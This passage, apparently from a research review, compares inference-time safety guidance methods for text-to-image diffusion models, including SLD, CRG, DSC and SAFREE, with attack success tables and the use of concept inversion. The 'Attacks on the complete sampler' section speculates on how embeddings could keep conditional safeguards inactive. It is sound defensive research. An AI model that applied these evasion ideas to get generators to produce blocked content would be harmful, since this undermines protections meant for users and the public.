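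This may explain why SLD's Max setting failed about four times as often as the negative prompt on Ring-A-Bell in Choi and colleagues' table, even though it is roughly a negative prompt with momentum. Their negative prompt contained only terms for sexual content. If they ran SLD with its default list, much of the gap could come from the wording. The same point supports the suspicion that results from attacks on everyday objects, which were tested against a description of a single object, understate how easily an attacker could overcome the default list.

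The proposed remedy compares each category's direction with the prompt's at every step and applies only the best match. On a larger set of prompts, this reduced SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%, but SAFREE's only from 41.5% to 37.5%. One drawback is that the method can miss something when a picture contains two unwanted things. If an operator excluded both cars and bicycles, it might correct only for the cars in a crowded street and leave a bicycle in the background.

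CRG handles two categories by correcting for one and then the other. When Choi and colleagues corrected for both violence and sexual content, failure rates for sexual content were one to four percentage points higher than with guidance for that category alone, and those for violence fell slightly. This seems the better approach for images that contain both, though it requires another noise prediction per step.

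### Decoupled Safety Control

SLD uses its prediction for the unwanted concept to define what to avoid, help detect it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that this approach fails when wanted and unwanted content overlap. For example, removing bicycles from an image of a street in Amsterdam might also remove the bicycle racks and part of the street.

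The method, DSC, is an extra layer on top of SLD or SAFREE. At each step it considers two possible corrections, one direct and one that protects the rest of the prompt. For each, it measures:

- how well the correction matches the evidence of unwanted content
- how compatible it is with what the prompt legitimately asks for
- how much the two conflict
- how much of the latent it covers

DSC rejects any correction that does not meet fixed limits on the last three measures, then uses the remaining correction that best matches the unwanted content. If neither correction passes, DSC adds none, and the underlying safeguard acts alone.

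The protective version subtracts the part of the correction that overlaps with the prompt's own direction. If the correction is $v$ and the direction to preserve is $w$, it becomes

$$v - \gamma\,\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

where $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict grows. With $v = (0.3, 0.4)$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 1$, only (0, 0.4) remains. DSC also starts to fade out its correction after 72% of the steps, when only fine detail is left to settle.

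The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests used 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiffAtk (which the paper calls UnlearnDiff) and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion.

| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 42.2 | 62.8 |
| RECE | 17.7 | 28.4 | 65.1 |
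| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| SLD with SGF | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |

On all three sets, SLD alone did much worse than RECE, the weight-level method, but SLD with DSC did better than RECE. At least on these prompts, guidance can work much better than the original SLD did.

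Human judgments support the improvement. Five doctoral students rated the MMA-Diffusion results without knowing which method had produced each image. They judged 15.3% of the images from SLD with DSC unsafe, close to the classifier's 16.9%. For SLD with SGF, they judged 44.1% unsafe, against the classifier's 29.7%, so the automatic scores made SGF look better than it was.

Gains were smaller on ordinary harmful requests. Across seven categories, DSC lowered SLD's average rate of harmful images from 17.0% to 13.1%, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

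These numbers can't be combined with those from Choi and colleagues. On Ring-A-Bell, ESD failed 45.6% of the time in the DSC study but 2.1% of the time in Choi and colleagues' study. The prompt subsets differ, and the trained copies of ESD may differ too. Someone would need to test CRG and DSC under the same conditions to determine whether CRG is better.

### Guidance on a model with edited weights

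Guidance and weight-level erasure act in different places, but Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that combining them often adds little benefit.

SLD relies on the model's response to the words the defender uses to describe unwanted content. If an edit has taught the model to ignore the word "church", SLD has nothing useful to subtract, but the model may still draw a church when an attacker supplies some other embedding.

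Shin and colleagues solved this with concept inversion, a technique attackers use. They ran it on the edited model to find an embedding that still produced the unwanted content, then used that embedding in place of the words SLD or SAFREE would normally use. The search took about 15 minutes per model.

They tested this on DUO, an edit that trains the model to prefer safe images over matching unsafe ones. Lower values of DUO's $\beta$ setting generally make the edit stronger and change pictures more. The next table shows the defence success rate (the percentage of images a classifier labelled safe) with SLD at its Medium setting. The sexual-content prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, and the 150 violence prompts came from I2P.

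| Content | $\beta$ | DUO alone | DUO with SLD | DUO with SLD and learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Sexual content | 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| Sexual content | 1000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 99.0 |
| Sexual content | 2000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Violence | 1000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
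| Violence | 2000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For sexual content, ordinary SLD raised the success rate by at most five percentage points and never lowered it. Shin and colleagues describe degradation in this task, which fits SAFREE but not ordinary SLD. SAFREE lowered the success rate at two of the four settings.

Violence is a clear exception to the claim in the paper's title. On the most lightly edited model, ordinary SLD raised the success rate from 18.7% to 58.0%. The words for violence presumably still worked there, as the explanation would predict for a light edit. But SLD had almost no effect after the equally light edit for sexual content, so the strength of the edit doesn't fully explain the results.

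The learned embedding improved every result but also changed the pictures more. At $\beta = 1000$, it raised the success rate for sexual content from 71.6% to 99.0%, while similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.771 to 0.630 (1 would mean identical). For sexual content, a stronger edit without any guidance achieved nearly the same result as a lighter edit with the learned embedding. DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ reached 92.6% with a similarity of 0.696, compared with 93.7% and 0.712 for DUO at $\beta = 2000$ with the embedding. The combination has a clearer advantage at the highest levels of safety, since no version of DUO alone came near 99%.

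An embedding learned on one edited model also worked on the others, with success rates for sexual content of at least 90% under SLD. This saves the defender effort and suggests that the edits left similar knowledge behind.

One learned embedding may not be enough against an attacker who can search for others. But guidance acts on noise predictions, and if quite different embeddings shift those predictions in similar ways, a single learned embedding could cover many of them. Running concept inversion again on the combined system would test this, but Shin and colleagues didn't do so.

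### Attacks on the complete sampler

The same test is missing for the other methods. The experiments on CRG and DSC used prompts from existing collections rather than attacks optimised against the complete guarded sampler. No such attack was found for DNG, SAFREE, SGF, the text-embedding and image-based methods, or the remedy for competing categories, though someone may have tried one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompts may get past CRG.

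Methods that act only under certain conditions also give an attacker a new target, because an attack can try to keep them inactive. CRG uses the undefended prediction below its threshold, and DNG does almost nothing while its estimate of $p$ is low. When DSC rejects both corrections, only SLD or SAFREE remains, and concept inversion has already overcome SLD's Medium setting. An embedding that kept these methods inactive wouldn't need to outweigh their corrections. It would still have to produce the concept, which tends to trigger detection. Nobody has measured how strongly producing the concept conflicts with avoiding detection.

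DSC could also have worse shattered gradients than SLD does, because a small change in an embedding can switch the whole correction, not just single elements. A failed gradient attack on DSC would therefore be weak evidence of robustness unless the tester had found a way around the shattered gradients.

Most of the scores, including all of Shin and colleagues', come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choi and colleagues also tested CRG, DNG and SAFREE on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where CRG's failure rate on the prompts made with Chin and colleagues' method was 6.0% on both models. On Stable Diffusion 3, DSC reduced SAFREE's failure rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%, but the study reports no results for SLD with DSC on that model. No results were found for any of these methods on FLUX, a newer family of image models.

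Newer models also raise a design problem. Many use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image, and some need only a few steps. SLD's Medium setting waits ten steps before it acts, so on a four-step model it would never start. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) therefore drops the warm-up and edits the velocity directly, using a separate safety classifier to choose the direction. The correction is proportional to

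$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. The factor is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and about 0.11 at $t = 0.1$, so nearly all the steering happens at the start. In the paper's examples, safe prompts gave almost the same pictures as the guidance grew stronger. An adaptive test would have to include the classifier in the optimisation as well as the image model, and no such test came to light for this method either.
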